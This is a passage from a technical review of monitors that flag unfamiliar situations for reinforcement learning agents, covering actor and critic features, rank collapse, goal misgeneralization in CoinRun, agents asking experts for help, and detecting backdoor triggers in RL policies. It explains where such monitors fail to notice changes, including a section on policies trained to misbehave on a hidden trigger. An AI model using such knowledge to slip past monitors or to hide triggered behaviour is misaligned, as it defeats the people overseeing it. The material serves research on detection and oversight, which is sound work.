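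This is how separating the two networks changed each quantity in PPO, relative to the shared representation:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two embeddings | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two embeddings are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's embedding ended up with about 1.7 times as much information about the level as the actor's, and about 100 times as much about which embeddings follow each other. The actor's embedding had over twice as much information about the action as the critic's. The same specialization appeared with the other two algorithms and in simulated robot control.

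A hypothetical example shows why. An agent on an assembly line inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. The number and type of parts differ between levels. The smallest representation that lets the actor act optimally has two states, accept and reject. Whether one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so the actor's I(Z; Z′) is zero. The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts are left. Its smallest representation has one state for each possible value, and these states follow each other in a predictable order and carry a lot of information about the level. But they don't show whether the current part is defective, so an agent that saw only the critic's states couldn't tell which parts to accept.

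These minimal representations would also miss different changes. Only the critic's features could reflect a line with more parts than any in training, and only the actor's would change if parts started arriving defective.

The trained networks kept far more information than the minimum they needed. Garcin and colleagues calculated how much of the information about the level in the observations remained in the actor's embedding. In PPO, the embedding kept 65% when the actor shared a representation with the critic and 52% when the two were separate. In the two related algorithms, it kept between 70% and 78%. Some of this information is unavoidable, since levels differ in how often each action is best.

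The actor's information about future reward rose 37%, even though a separate actor isn't trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced this gain to the data. The actor extracted about 90% of the available value information whether or not the networks were separate, but the separate critic influenced learning so that the agent reached observations containing more of that information. The critic can therefore affect what a reference set contains even if the monitor doesn't use the critic's features.

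### Which network should a monitor read?

The critic's features look like the better choice for detecting unfamiliar levels or a change in the environment's dynamics. They contain plenty of information for a monitor that checks whether each embedding is a plausible successor to the last, while the actor's features contain almost none. The actor's features may be better for detecting a jammed motor, because a pair of consecutive embeddings reveals more about which action took effect. The monitor could compare that action with the one the agent chose.

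The critic's sensitivity to levels also has a cost. An agent that generalizes well can handle most new levels, so a monitor that flags every one of them would mostly raise false alarms. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average reward on its training levels and on all levels is at most:

√(2D² × I(Z_A; L) / number of training levels)

Z_A is the actor's embedding, and D bounds the size of the possible rewards. Having little information about the level in Z_A therefore guarantees a small gap, but makes it harder for a monitor to tell levels apart.

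These experiments measured how well embeddings distinguish the training levels from one another, but they did not test novelty detection. A new level's embedding could still fall among those of familiar levels. The study also covers only algorithms that learn from their own recent play, so it excludes the DQN. The safest inference is that a monitor should read both networks where they are separate. If each of two detectors has a false-alarm rate of 1%, their combined rate is at most 2%. Garcin and colleagues also found that separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, which is a good reason to separate them even without a monitor.

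### Agents' features can lose rank

An embedding of 512 numbers may use far fewer than 512 directions. If the embeddings of many observations form the rows of a matrix, its singular values measure how far the data extend in each direction. The effective rank counts the directions that account for most of this extent. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total.

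In experiments, the feature rank of value networks rose at first and then dropped steeply. When DQN agents learned Atari games from a fixed dataset, only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature directions were still active at the end. The network had begun to give different states similar embeddings. Performance usually fell along with the rank, and more training updates per unit of data lowered both further.

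The cause appears to be bootstrapping, in which the network trains toward targets computed from its own earlier predictions. The rank did not collapse when Kumar and colleagues trained on the observed total rewards instead. It still collapsed when they restarted the network from scratch for each new set of targets, and when they used a dataset four times as large.

Features can lose more information about the state when rewards are sparse. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found a higher feature rank in Pong, where points come often, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. In games with sparse rewards, some agents' features collapsed into a few dimensions or to nearly zero for every state. One plausible explanation is that before the agent finds any reward, its value network may predict zero everywhere,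 which doesn't require telling states apart.

Policy networks lose rank too. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents with separate actors and critics and saw the policy's rank decline in five of six Atari games and seven of eight simulated-robot setups. In the worst cases, every unit in the penultimate layer was dead, outputting zero for all observations, so the policy gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. The Atari policies that collapsed had ranks below ten.

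The policy and value networks can collapse at different times. In the game Phoenix, the policy collapsed while the value network's rank was still high. In Gravitar, which has sparse rewards, the value network's rank collapsed first. Sharing layers between the two made collapse less likely in games with frequent rewards but caused a complete collapse in Gravitar. Anyone choosing a network to monitor should therefore measure the rank of both.

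Ranks from different papers are not directly comparable. Moalla and colleagues square the singular values before applying the 99% rule, and Lyle and colleagues count the singular values above a fixed cutoff. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten of 0.3 has an effective rank of 11 by Kumar and colleagues' definition and 1 by Moalla and colleagues'.

Newer work shows that low rank can be temporary and doesn't always stop an agent from improving. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on a miniature version of Breakout. The standard agent took about 40 million steps to reach the rank that the paper's modified agent had from early on. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied wide critics (2,048 units per layer) trained with up to 16 updates per step of experience.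 On the HalfCheetah task, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant and its rank fell, yet the agent's reward kept rising.

Bu and colleagues' result is more worrying for monitoring than an outright policy collapse. People will notice a collapse because the agent performs badly, but an agent that performs well using a fraction of its features gives no sign that its monitor has little information to work with.

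### What low rank does to distance scores

Embeddings of normal data can have low rank for two reasons. The network may map every possible input into the same few directions, in which case novel inputs land there too and most differences between them and normal inputs are lost. Alternatively, normal data may occupy only a few of the many directions the network can use. A novel input may then leave the usual directions, which is a very clear signal of novelty. The rank of the reference set is the same in both cases, but one could distinguish them by feeding the network deliberately altered observations and checking whether their embeddings stay in the subspace that normal data occupy.

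Mahalanobis distance is unreliable in unused directions because it divides by their variance, which is close to zero. Suppose an embedding has two features and the second is always exactly twice the first on normal data. The covariance matrix then has no inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant, chosen for numerical convenience, to the variance in every direction. If the first feature has mean 0 and variance 1, a new embedding of (1, 2.1) scores about 21 with a constant of 0.0001 and about 1.3 with a constant of 0.01. The 5% threshold for two dimensions is 5.99, so the detector raises an alarm only with the smaller constant.

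PCA avoids the problem but discards any evidence in the directions it drops. Dead units are an extreme case, because a unit that is silent on the whole reference set has zero variance there. PCA therefore drops it, although its first nonzero output would be good evidence of novelty. A monitor could also count units that are active now but never were on the reference set, which would require little extra computation, but this has yet to be tested.

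Nearest-neighbor distance doesn't require a matrix inverse, but its weakness in low-variance directions now applies to nearly the whole embedding. If every unit is dead, all distances are zero and the embeddings can't be scaled to length 1.

### Features that hold more than the task needs

Some evidence suggests that policy and value features do not always discard too much. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined a PPO agent that had played CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. They grouped the activations of a hidden layer into a small number of patterns and traced how each affected the value estimate. The patterns corresponded to recognizable things such as coins, buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges.

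To check this, they edited the network's weights to remove its response to buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network must still have had other ways to recognize them. This redundancy should help a monitor, because an object represented in several ways is less likely to vanish from the embedding.

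But everything in that list matters for playing the game. The clearest example of features keeping irrelevant information came from an agent that Hilton and colleagues trained on only 100 levels. Its features focused on background objects, apparently because it had memorized how long each level would take. It finished nearly all of its training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished about 99% of new levels, and their features mostly tracked objects that mattered. A monitor could probably recognize new scenery more easily with the first agent's features, but few people would want to deploy an agent that does so poorly on new levels.

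These findings also come from the third of five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues found the features in other layers much harder to interpret, so their work doesn't establish that the same objects are still distinct in the penultimate layer.

Two of the network's errors suggest how a novel object could go undetected. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin, and the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for one step. In another level, the network detected a buzzsaw where the agent itself was crouching, and the estimate dropped from 94% to 85%. In both cases, something unusual activated a familiar feature, so a distance score would tend to be low, as it would for an ordinary coin or buzzsaw.

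Even if the embedding contains information about a change, a distance score may not detect it. A decoder trained on labeled examples learns which direction to read, whereas a distance score combines all directions. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a novel condition shifts one of them by 4. A detector that read only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.998. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises on average from 512 to 528, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its AUROC is only about 0.64.

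Li and colleagues measured both problems in four image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of normal and novel images to estimate how much information the embeddings held for telling the two apart. On the harder sets of novel images, even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups well. They treat its remaining error as irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also found that computing the Mahalanobis score from only the most useful principal components raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

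Finding those components required examples of the novel images, and the best components differed between kinds of novelty. In one network, the 32 components that most improved detection on one set of novel images made it worse on two other sets.

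## What happens when the novelty is something the agent never needed to notice?

The coin in the video game CoinRun is the best-studied example of a property that matters but always appeared with another cue in training. An agent could earn full reward without representing the coin, so the game is a hard test for a monitor that reads the agent's features.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies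 and cleared gaps, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts at random. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward function R. The other is that it follows a fixed rule d with no goal behind it:

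p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that each reward function or rule has before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt is larger than p_dev.

They calculated both quantities on a small gridworld. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location was several million times more likely under the goal-directed explanation than under the fixed-rule one. The fixed rule better explained paths from a policy that had memorized one route and then started somewhere else. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

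This competence makes the problem harder for a monitor. An agent that has lost its abilities soon ends up in strange states, and a detector can respond to those even if it missed the original change. But a CoinRun agent that has just run past the coin is still surrounded by familiar platforms and enemies, doing what it did in training.

### Which cue does the network learn?

The agent could have succeeded in training by learning either "move right" or "move to the wall". To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going right every time. But the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they shared their convolutional layers.

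It is hard to predict which cue a network will rely on. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so color counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes, then tested each agent on every possible pairing of 24 objects. In those tests, however, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did.

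The choices were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had seen in training. Unfamiliar objects therefore didn't make the agents behave erratically, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on erratic behavior to detect novelty.

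Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A cue that already works seems to inhibit learning new ones. Something similar may happen in CoinRun, where "move right" is probably easier to learn than "find the coin" and leaves little error from which to learn about the coin.

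When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often. Such varied training is the best remedy if the designers know in advance that the coin might move, but it does little for the monitor. Although it gives the agent an incentive to represent the coin, it also makes moved coins part of the agent's normal experience, so the monitor no longer needs to flag them.

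### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a monitor could help an agent that had learned the wrong goal. They trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 of the random-coin levels. At each step, a score determined whether the agent took its own action or requested one from the expert.

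Five of the scores used only the agent's output:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the logit (the raw score before the softmax function) of the highest-scoring action
- the probability of the action the agent had sampled
- the logit of that sampled action
- the entropy of the action probabilities

Two more methods used Deep SVDD, one on the raw image and the other on the agent's penultimate layer. Trinh and colleagues didn't subtract the price of an expert's time from the reward, because it varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared the methods at equal rates of asking the expert.

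The agent did better using any of the five output-based scores to decide when to ask for help than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The scores did not differ significantly. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when the coin came into view.

In training, reaching the end of the level meant touching the coin, which ended the episode, so the agent never had to choose an action after that. Standing at the wall with the game still running is therefore a new situation whether or not the network represents coins. This explanation is simpler than Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin to be found.

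The request rates also suggest that the scores changed little overall. When the threshold was set so that a given percentage of training scores would trigger a request, the agent asked on nearly the same percentage of steps in the test levels, so the detection rate over all steps was about equal to the false-alarm rate. This doesn't rule out a response to the coin, because the coin is on screen only part of the time. If it were in view on 10% of steps and the agent asked on 20% of those but 10% of the rest, the overall rate would be 11%. Stronger evidence against such a response is that Trinh and colleagues examined the runs and seldom saw requests near the coin.

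With raw images, Deep SVDD barely improved on the output-based scores, possibly because the coin occupies few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, all of which vary between levels. It did better with the agent's own features, which is the advantage people hope for from them. But the feature-based detector spread its requests over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between them and the appearance of the coin.

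### Why is random asking so hard to beat?

The study's most useful comparison is with an agent that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD on the agent's features and significantly better than all five output-based scores.

A rough calculation shows how random requests can do so well. Suppose a level takes 200 steps, and one expert action during the 10 steps around the coin is enough to collect it. A perfect coin detector would ask on those 10 steps, or 5% of the level, and always succeed. An agent that asks at random on 5% of steps has a 40% chance of asking at least once in that window, and one that asks on 20% of steps has an 89% chance. An agent whose novelty score triggers requests only at the far wall has no chance of asking in the window, at any request rate. In the real game, a single expert action may not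 be enough, since the agent takes over again on the next step.

Almost any request to a competent expert is likely to help, so beating an agent that gets no help is only weak evidence that a detector works. Asking at random, at the same rate, is a fairer baseline because it gives the agent the same amount of help without using any information about the situation.

The reward curves still measure detection only indirectly. A score does well on them if it triggers requests for help where help is useful, and those places may be familiar. A detector could also flag the moved coin too late to increase the reward. Labeling each frame by whether it contained a misplaced coin and calculating an AUROC would measure detection directly.

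### Helpers that trained on the test levels

To estimate the room for improvement, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two helpers on the random-coin levels, with the expert available. At each step, a helper selects either the agent's action or the expert's. One helper received the raw image as input, and the other received only the agent's penultimate-layer features. Neither would be a realistic monitor, because nobody can train on a novelty they haven't anticipated.

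Both helpers were far better than every detector and than random asking. They even outperformed the expert playing alone. They had learned to ask in quite different places:

| What the helper saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image asked consistently when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The one with the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. A sizable share of the coins were on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a helper that couldn't locate the coin.

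Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. If so, any detector that relies on those features without further training will be fundamentally limited, which would explain why Deep SVDD failed.

### Do the features really lack the coin?

A helper that doesn't use a piece of information may still have access to it, so the inference is plausible but not certain. The helper learned from reward, and asking near ledges already earned a lot of it. Like the original agent, it had an easy cue that worked well and little pressure to look for a harder one. Its behavior suggests that ledges were easier to read from the features than coins were, or at least that it learned to use ledges first.

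A more direct test would be a probe, a decoder trained only to detect whether a coin is in view. If it did no better than chance on new levels, that would be much stronger evidence, though not proof, that the features contain no information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues did not run this test.

The request rates in the table can't replace a probe. The features-only helper asked 7.3 percentage points less often when the coin was present. Its decisions depend only on the features, so the feature distributions with and without the coin must have a total variation distance of at least 0.073. But frames with a coin may also differ from other frames in their terrain, which could account for the whole difference. Such a lower bound can also be far below the true distance. The same calculation gives 0.114 for the raw images, whose true distance is 1 because no image both contains and lacks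 a visible coin.

Langosco and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that the coin is entirely absent from the agents' internal features. Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the far right misgeneralized less often than this baseline predicted. The obvious interpretation is that the agents sometimes went for the coin.

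There is a rival explanation. Langosco and colleagues count a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. If a visible coin in an odd place caused the agent to die or get stuck more often, those runs would drop out of the count. Here is how that could look, with invented numbers:

| Outcome in 100 levels | Invisible coin | Visible coin |
|---|---|---|
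| Touches the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Misses it and reaches the end | 55 | 45 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 5 | 15 |

The measured rate of goal misgeneralization falls from 55% to 45%, but the agent collects no more coins than before.

This matters for what the agent pursues, but it matters less for a monitor, because both explanations require the coin to change the agent's actions. These agents have no memory, and the image affects their actions only through the network's final layers. If the coin's pixels left the penultimate features unchanged, each outcome would be equally likely whether the coin was visible or invisible. So unless the gap comes from chance or from how the baseline was calculated, the coin changes the features of at least some agents.

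That trace may be faint. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, and found no discernible difference at any stage. But the value estimate is a single number, and the features could change without affecting it. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the estimate most, the end wall stood out consistently and the coin occasionally. Hilton and colleagues had also found a response to coins in a middle layer of a different CoinRun agent.

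Trinh and colleagues say in their abstract that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all, which goes further than their evidence. It is safer to conclude that any representation of the coin was too weak, or in the wrong form, for Deep SVDD to detect. Trinh and colleagues also trained their own agents, which may represent the coin more weakly than Langosco and colleagues' agents do.

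### A familiar coin in an unfamiliar place

Another difficulty would remain even if the features represented the coin well. Every training level contained a coin, so the coin itself is familiar. The novelty is the coin without the end wall beside it, and a detector has to respond to that combination.

Suppose feature w is 1 when the wall is in view, which happens in 10% of training frames, and 0 otherwise. Feature c responds to the coin. Because the two objects appear together in training, c equals w plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A coin in the middle of the level gives w = 0 and c = 1. Both values are ordinary on their own, but the difference between them is 10 standard deviations from its usual value of zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore about 100, compared with an average of 2 for training frames.

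Straight-line distances, which are weak in low-variance directions, would barely register the same frame, and Deep SVDD might or might not respond to it.

Trinh and colleagues didn't try Mahalanobis distance, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the features lack information about the coin or the detector ignores unusual combinations of feature values. The comparison would be easy to run with the same agents. If the features contain no information about the coin, Mahalanobis distance will fail too.

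### YRC-Bench: nineteen environments

CoinRun is one game with one kind of novelty. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same decision, when to hand control to an expert, in many more settings. "YRC" stands for "yield and request control". The results below come from the paper's first version, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, from February 2025. The group revised the paper before publication, so the exact counts are best treated as preliminary.

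That version reports on 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In most of them, the test conditions are a harder version of the training conditions, such as a larger grid or more complex terrain. The robot arm has to handle shapes and colors that it never saw in training. The benchmark includes CoinRun, but makes its levels harder instead of moving the coin to the middle. The results therefore provide more evidence about agents facing tasks that are too hard for them than about agents that overlook a crucial object.

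Unlike the earlier study, it deducts α × R̄ from the agent's reward for each step the expert takes, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert normally earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. With α = 0.5, an agent that asks for help on 20 steps loses 1 point. With α = 1, an agent that always asks scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested each method with several values of α and combined the results into one score.

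They also had to choose thresholds without access to the expert or the test conditions, so they simulated the setup on the training levels, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the finished agent as the expert. This requires knowing roughly how badly the finished agent will do under the test conditions. They left out environments where they couldn't create a suitable weak agent, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would be in general.

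### What the detectors achieved

Random asking was again hard to beat. With its rate chosen in the rehearsal, it outperformed more sophisticated methods in several of the 19 environments. No method came first in more than 3 of them.

Scores based on the agent's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, especially among the video games and robot tasks. In Trinh and colleagues' study, Deep SVDD on the agent's features had beaten the output-based scores. The kind of novelty may explain the difference. A harder level can make the agent unsure what to do, which shows in its action probabilities, but a misplaced coin doesn't, because the agent was going to run to the right anyway. Danesh and colleagues similarly suggest that simple scores are often enough when a change mainly affects the agent's behavior rather than the look of the environment.

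Deep SVDD's poor results are weak evidence against it, because the experimenters did not tune it and the paper describes its decision rule inconsistently. In the main text, a large distance from the center correctly marks a state as novel, but in the appendix, the agent hands over control when its anomaly score is *below* the threshold, so it would ask for help in the most familiar states. This is probably an error carried over from the description of the confidence scores, where a low value does indicate trouble. If the code followed the appendix, however, the comparison would be invalid. Anyone relying on this result can check the public code.

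Deep SVDD had one clear success, in a grid puzzle where the agent must get past lava. There, the version that used the agent's hidden features and action probabilities was one of the two methods that came closest to a helper trained on the test conditions. The other method used the gap between the two highest action probabilities.

### What the trained helpers achieved

Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers with PPO under the test conditions, with the expert present, as Trinh and colleagues had done. The helpers received the same seven kinds of input as the Deep SVDD detectors. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers whose input included the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's internal information. The advantage was largest in the video games and robot tasks, and small in the grid puzzles, where the observation is already a compact description of the scene.

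This fits the CoinRun result, which Danesh and colleagues take to mean that an agent trained only to act doesn't learn helpful, easily extracted information about uncertainty. That doesn't mean a novelty detector should read the raw observation instead. A trained helper gets feedback on which details of the image matter, whereas a detector fitted to normal data has to treat every unusual detail as potentially important. On CoinRun with the moved coin, Deep SVDD did worse with raw images than with the agent's features, although the raw images certainly contained the coin.

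The robot tasks show that missing information is only part of the problem. On all five, even the weakest trained helper did clearly better than every detector. In a task where the arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest helper used only the agent's action probabilities and scored 0.83, while the best detectors, also based on the agent's output, scored 0.73. On the other four tasks, the trained helpers led the alternatives by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

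A better threshold would rarely have closed such gaps. When Danesh and colleagues chose the thresholds using the real test conditions, results barely improved in most environments, though CoinRun and one other game were notable exceptions. Replacing the detectors with trained helpers produced substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. No novelty score could have produced all of that gain, because a trained helper also learns what the expert is good at and when asking for its help is worthwhile.

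## Which changes do these features register, and should harmless ones count?

A policy with a backdoor is the opposite of the agent that ignored the coin. Someone with access to training has taught the network to misbehave whenever a particular cue, the trigger, is in view. Reward depended on reacting to the trigger, so the network's features are a sensible place to look for it.

### A cue that training made important

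*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies triggers that look like an ordinary part of the environment but almost never appear by chance.

The first test, in Breakout, used an existing defense that filters the agent's observations. The filter uses clean frames to estimate the subspace that normal images occupy, then projects each new frame onto it, which should remove anything foreign. It removed a conspicuous mark from the screen but left the trigger that looked like scenery, and the agent kept misbehaving.

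Their second experiment used a PPO agent in a gridworld, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent with the backdoor succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger, as did a clean agent, so ordinary testing would not have exposed it. Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations of 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes and built a very simple detector:

1. For each unit, find a low and a high percentile of its clean activations, such as the 2nd and the 98th.
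2. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside these limits.
3. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

With the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the detector flagged 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and 3% of clean ones.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. They come from the best of nine pairs of percentiles and 80 thresholds, and a defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't know which combination to choose. The detector also classified whole episodes, so some of its alarms may have come too late to help. Because the filter and the detector were tested in different environments, the study doesn't compare them directly.

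The result still makes sense. As with the coin, a policy without memory can react to the trigger only if the trigger changes the activations in its last hidden layer. Those activations don't have to be unusual, though. In this gridworld the trigger earned the same kind of reward as the goal, so the network could have represented the two in the same way, and its features would then have looked familiar. But when Vyas and colleagues compared responses to the trigger and the goal, some of the actor's 256 units differed significantly.

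### Visual changes that only look harmless

A new background, different lighting or camera noise does not change the task, but the policy may still depend on what has changed. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that an agent rewarded for moving through the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer, and also on clouds, because these change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard learned to earn a reward of 5,000. Redesigning the scoreboard would probably make that agent fail, even though the task would be the same.

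Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, measured this kind of damage one change at a time. Their platform game separates appearance from physics and reward, so an experimenter can alter a single visual property and leave the rest alone. They trained PPO agents under one appearance and tested them under another, with ten training runs for each of 34 pairs. These are some of the results:

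| Appearance in training | Appearance in the test | Relative fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black background | Background of random noise | 98.9% |
| Black background | Purple, lime and indigo backgrounds | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue backgrounds | Purple, lime and indigo backgrounds | 18.8% |
| One background picture | A different picture | 9.6% |
| Three background pictures | A different picture | −1.3% (a slight rise) |
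| Normal colors | All hues rotated by 180 degrees | 98.8% |
| Normal lighting | Four extra lights | 95.5% |
| Clean image | Strong pixel noise | 85.6% |
| No other characters | 27 kinds of other character | 0.0% |
| No other shapes | Seven shapes that look like the agent | 92.0% |

With purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, one agent failed almost completely, while another lost less than a fifth of its successes. Whether a background is harmless therefore depends on the agent. This fits the earlier distinction between nuisances that varied in training, which a network can learn to ignore, and nuisances that never changed.

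How much performance drops depends on the measure. Under the color and noise filters, the distance agents traveled fell by only 11.7% on average, but their success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11, because success required covering nearly the whole course. Cherepanov and colleagues also used each agent's best result during training, so a typical agent at the end of training would probably do worse.

Whether a change is harmful depends on the agent in robotics too. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies for a simulated robot hand under new colors, moving backgrounds and different camera views. Policies from two training methods failed almost completely under the new colors and backgrounds but did better with a moved camera. A policy trained with a third method lost only about 23% of its performance under the milder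 moving backgrounds.

A change in appearance, such as a new tablecloth, can justify an alarm because it can make a policy perform worse. *Mask World Model* (2026) changed tablecloths, lighting and object colors for real robots that had learned from demonstrations, and even the most robust policy kept only 62% of its normal performance. *RoHIL* (2026) traces failures under changed lighting partly to an image encoder whose features drift. Anchoring the encoder and changing the training data together raised success at plugging in a USB connector from 33% and 57% in the two test conditions to 100% in both. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) found that every agent it tested still depended somewhat on surface appearance.

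### When does a moved embedding matter?

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for a policy without memory, a purely visual change can affect the return only through the probability of each action in each underlying state:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

Here s is the true state of the game, O_ξ gives the probability of each image o under the visual settings ξ, and π is the policy. If new settings leave these action probabilities the same in every state, the return stays the same. Because the network computes its actions from the embedding, a visual change that lowers the return must move the embeddings of at least some states. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and Li (2024) reach a related conclusion from theory and from simulated control tasks with visual distractors. They find that keeping the training and test representations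 close matters most for narrowing the gap in performance.

An embedding can move a long way without affecting the action. Suppose an agent has a two-number embedding and chooses action 1 whenever the first number is positive. The embedding starts at (0.5, 0). A new background moves it to (0.5, 10), and the choice stays the same. From the same starting point, a slight change in lighting moves it to (−0.1, 0), and the choice flips. The harmless change moves the embedding a straight-line distance of 10, while the harmful one moves it only 0.6.

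Real embeddings can change in many ways without affecting the agent's action. A Breakout DQN chooses by comparing four Q-values, and those comparisons depend on at most three directions in its 512-number embedding. A shift along any of the other 509 directions has no effect on the action. A score restricted to the three directions would ignore such shifts, but it would effectively be a score on the agent's output, with the weaknesses already described for policy entropy.

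*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* shows how many false alarms this can cause. Its experimenters changed the shapes and positions of objects, not the backgrounds, and the robots had learned by imitation. The cluster-center detector mentioned earlier flagged 76% of the runs in which the robot succeeded. The paper's own method requires two signs of trouble, an unfamiliar embedding and high uncertainty about the next actions:

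| Rule for raising an alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 100% | 95% |
| Both signs | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% |

Requiring both signs removes many false alarms, but it also misses any agent that is confidently wrong, such as one that runs past a misplaced coin.

There seems to be no published count of how often a distance score on a reinforcement learning agent's features flags backgrounds that the agent handles well. Cherepanov and colleagues measured behavior but not embeddings. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran their detectors only where the agent had failed, but their Pong results show that a larger visual change isn't always easier to detect. As they increased the blur, the ensemble's best AUROC fell by about 0.07, and as they made the pixels coarser, it fell from 0.823 to 0.634. The plain Mahalanobis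 score also gave uneven results on frames from other Atari games, which is another reason not to judge how detectable a change is by how large it looks.

### The case for flagging only what threatens the task

By Mittag and colleagues' broad definition of out-of-distribution, a repainted wall is novel and a good detector should flag it.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, object that a robot trained under white ceilings may drive just as well under black ones. They want the system to flag unfamiliar obstacles but not unfamiliar wall colors. One network predicts collisions from the camera image and the planned steering. A second network, trained to reconstruct familiar images, turns each new image into several familiar-looking versions. If these versions differ only in floor color, the collision predictions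 agree and the robot keeps driving. If an unknown object appears as a box in one version and as open floor in another, the predictions differ and the robot signals for help.

They tested this on recordings from a small car in a building it had not seen in training. The table gives the share of crashes that each rule would have averted, on the assumption that human help always works:

| Reason for requesting help | Car drives itself 50% of the time | Car drives itself 90% of the time |
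|---|---|---|
| Image is improbable | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One network predicts a collision | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Ensemble predicts a collision | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble, with reconstructed images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

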